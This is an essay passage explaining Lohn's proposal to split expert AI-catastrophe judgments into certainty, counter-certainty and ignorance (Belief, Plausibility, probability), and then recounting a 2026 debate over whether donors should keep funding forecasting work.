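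In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) proposes asking experts for more than a probability. Suppose you have seen only three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so your *Belief* in rolling a star is 1/6. At most four sides could have one, so the *Plausibility* of a star is 4/6. The gap between the two numbers comes from the three sides you haven't seen. If you had to give a probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star.

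For AI, Lohn would have each expert divide 100% between certainty that the catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Then

Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I

Probability = C / (C + N)

The same probability can come from very different states of mind. The table uses Lohn's examples, which start from the 25% given by worried experts and the 0.1% given by sceptics before their debates in 2023.

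| | C | N | I | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worried, no ignorance | 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Worried, almost total ignorance | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 0.05% | 99.85% | 25% |
| Sceptical, half ignorant | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.05% | 50.05% | 0.1% |

In the last two rows, both people have the same Belief in catastrophe, but their probabilities differ by a factor of 250 because they disagree about how much evidence there is against it. If the two groups really differ in this way, the most useful intermediate questions would be about whether safeguards work, and more questions about frightening incidents would do little to bring their probabilities closer. Lohn acknowledges that nobody has asked the two groups for these numbers, but expects from their stated reasons that their Beliefs would differ.

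The method has serious weaknesses. In the second row, the 25% depends entirely on the ratio of two tiny numbers. If the expert had put N at 0.05%, the probability would have been 50%, though he would still be claiming to know almost nothing. Plausibility is also close to 100% for any claim that nobody has collected evidence against, such as the alien landing. Lohn thinks such high figures might lead governments to act more aggressively on AI, but the same reasoning would require them to act on many other things.

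Analysts must also choose how to combine experts' judgments. Lohn gives the example of two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If both are ignorant about the rest, their combined Belief in catastrophe is 32%. If they instead assign the rest to there being no catastrophe, it is 3% or 4%, depending on which of two standard rules the analyst uses. Lohn accepts that the rules can give strange results and that Belief may be less accurate than probability, since forecasters have had more practice with probabilities.

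The method's biggest drawback for judging forecasters is that an outcome can't show whether someone's Belief was right. If the catastrophe doesn't happen, any Belief below 100% is compatible with that outcome. Lohn would keep probabilities and add two questions about the strength of the evidence on each side. The method can then help organisers choose what to ask while they continue to score probabilities.

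### Whether the work deserves its funding

In 2026, people who had paid for much of this work began to argue about whether to continue. In *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, a writer who signs as Marcus, and who had been the top-ranked trader on Manifold for about a year, estimated that effective altruist donors had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. He said that he could find no important decision that it had clearly improved. By contrast, the same donors could point to malaria deaths prevented and hens released from cages. He thought forecasting survived because it is an enjoyable game that feels like work.

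Rosenberg, who declared his interest as head of the Forecasting Research Institute, agreed with many of the criticisms. But he said the institute had informed AI companies' safety policies and advised US national security officials, mostly in ways he couldn't make public. One example he could share was the 2022 tournament. Its participants expected AI to master most existing benchmarks within a few years, and their disagreements turned out to be about other things. This partly inspired Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, to fund better benchmarks.

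A critic objected that little would remain of Rosenberg's reply without the parts about AI, and that being cited or consulted doesn't show that a decision got better. The critic concluded that the institute should compete for money with other work on AI safety. Rosenberg largely accepted this, but wanted "AI measurement" to be its own category in the AI safety budget. He also said that the institute had shown its confidential cases to its funders.

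Others thought the money had gone to the wrong things. A commenter from the Swift Centre, a forecasting consultancy, complained that donors had funded platforms and research but had spent hardly anything on helping officials use forecasts. An employee of Founders Pledge, another funder, doubted that any institution would act differently on a forecast of 63% than on one of 65%, so further gains in precision were probably not worth funding. He valued the process of forecasting more than the forecasts, because it makes an organisation write down clear questions and notice where its members disagree. By then Coefficient Giving had closed its separate forecasting fund, which according to one commenter had given out $15.9 million in 2025. Marcus still expected Coefficient Giving to spend at least $5 million a year on forecasting from its other programmes.

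Rosenberg's case depends partly on forecasting skill carrying over from nearer questions to catastrophes. He expects the next few years to provide "a lot of answers on whose forecasts we should trust", because thoughtful people disagree so widely about what the world will look like in 2030. That is a reasonable hope for questions about AI's abilities and economic effects. Extending it to extinction assumes that the people who are right about 2030 will also be right about what comes afterwards, and the 1997 forecasts of nuclear war give reason to doubt that. He also pointed out that the two schools are hard to compare fairly, because the institute has found surprisingly few experts who expect AI to transform the world soon.

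A stronger argument for funding forecasts on nearer questions is that they are useful even if skill on them doesn't carry over to catastrophes. A forecast of what each option would do in the next two years can help an AI company decide how hard its safeguards should be to bypass, or a government decide whether to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Donors could judge this work by whether the forecasts were accurate and whether anyone changed a decision because of them, without waiting to find out whose forecasts about extinction were right.
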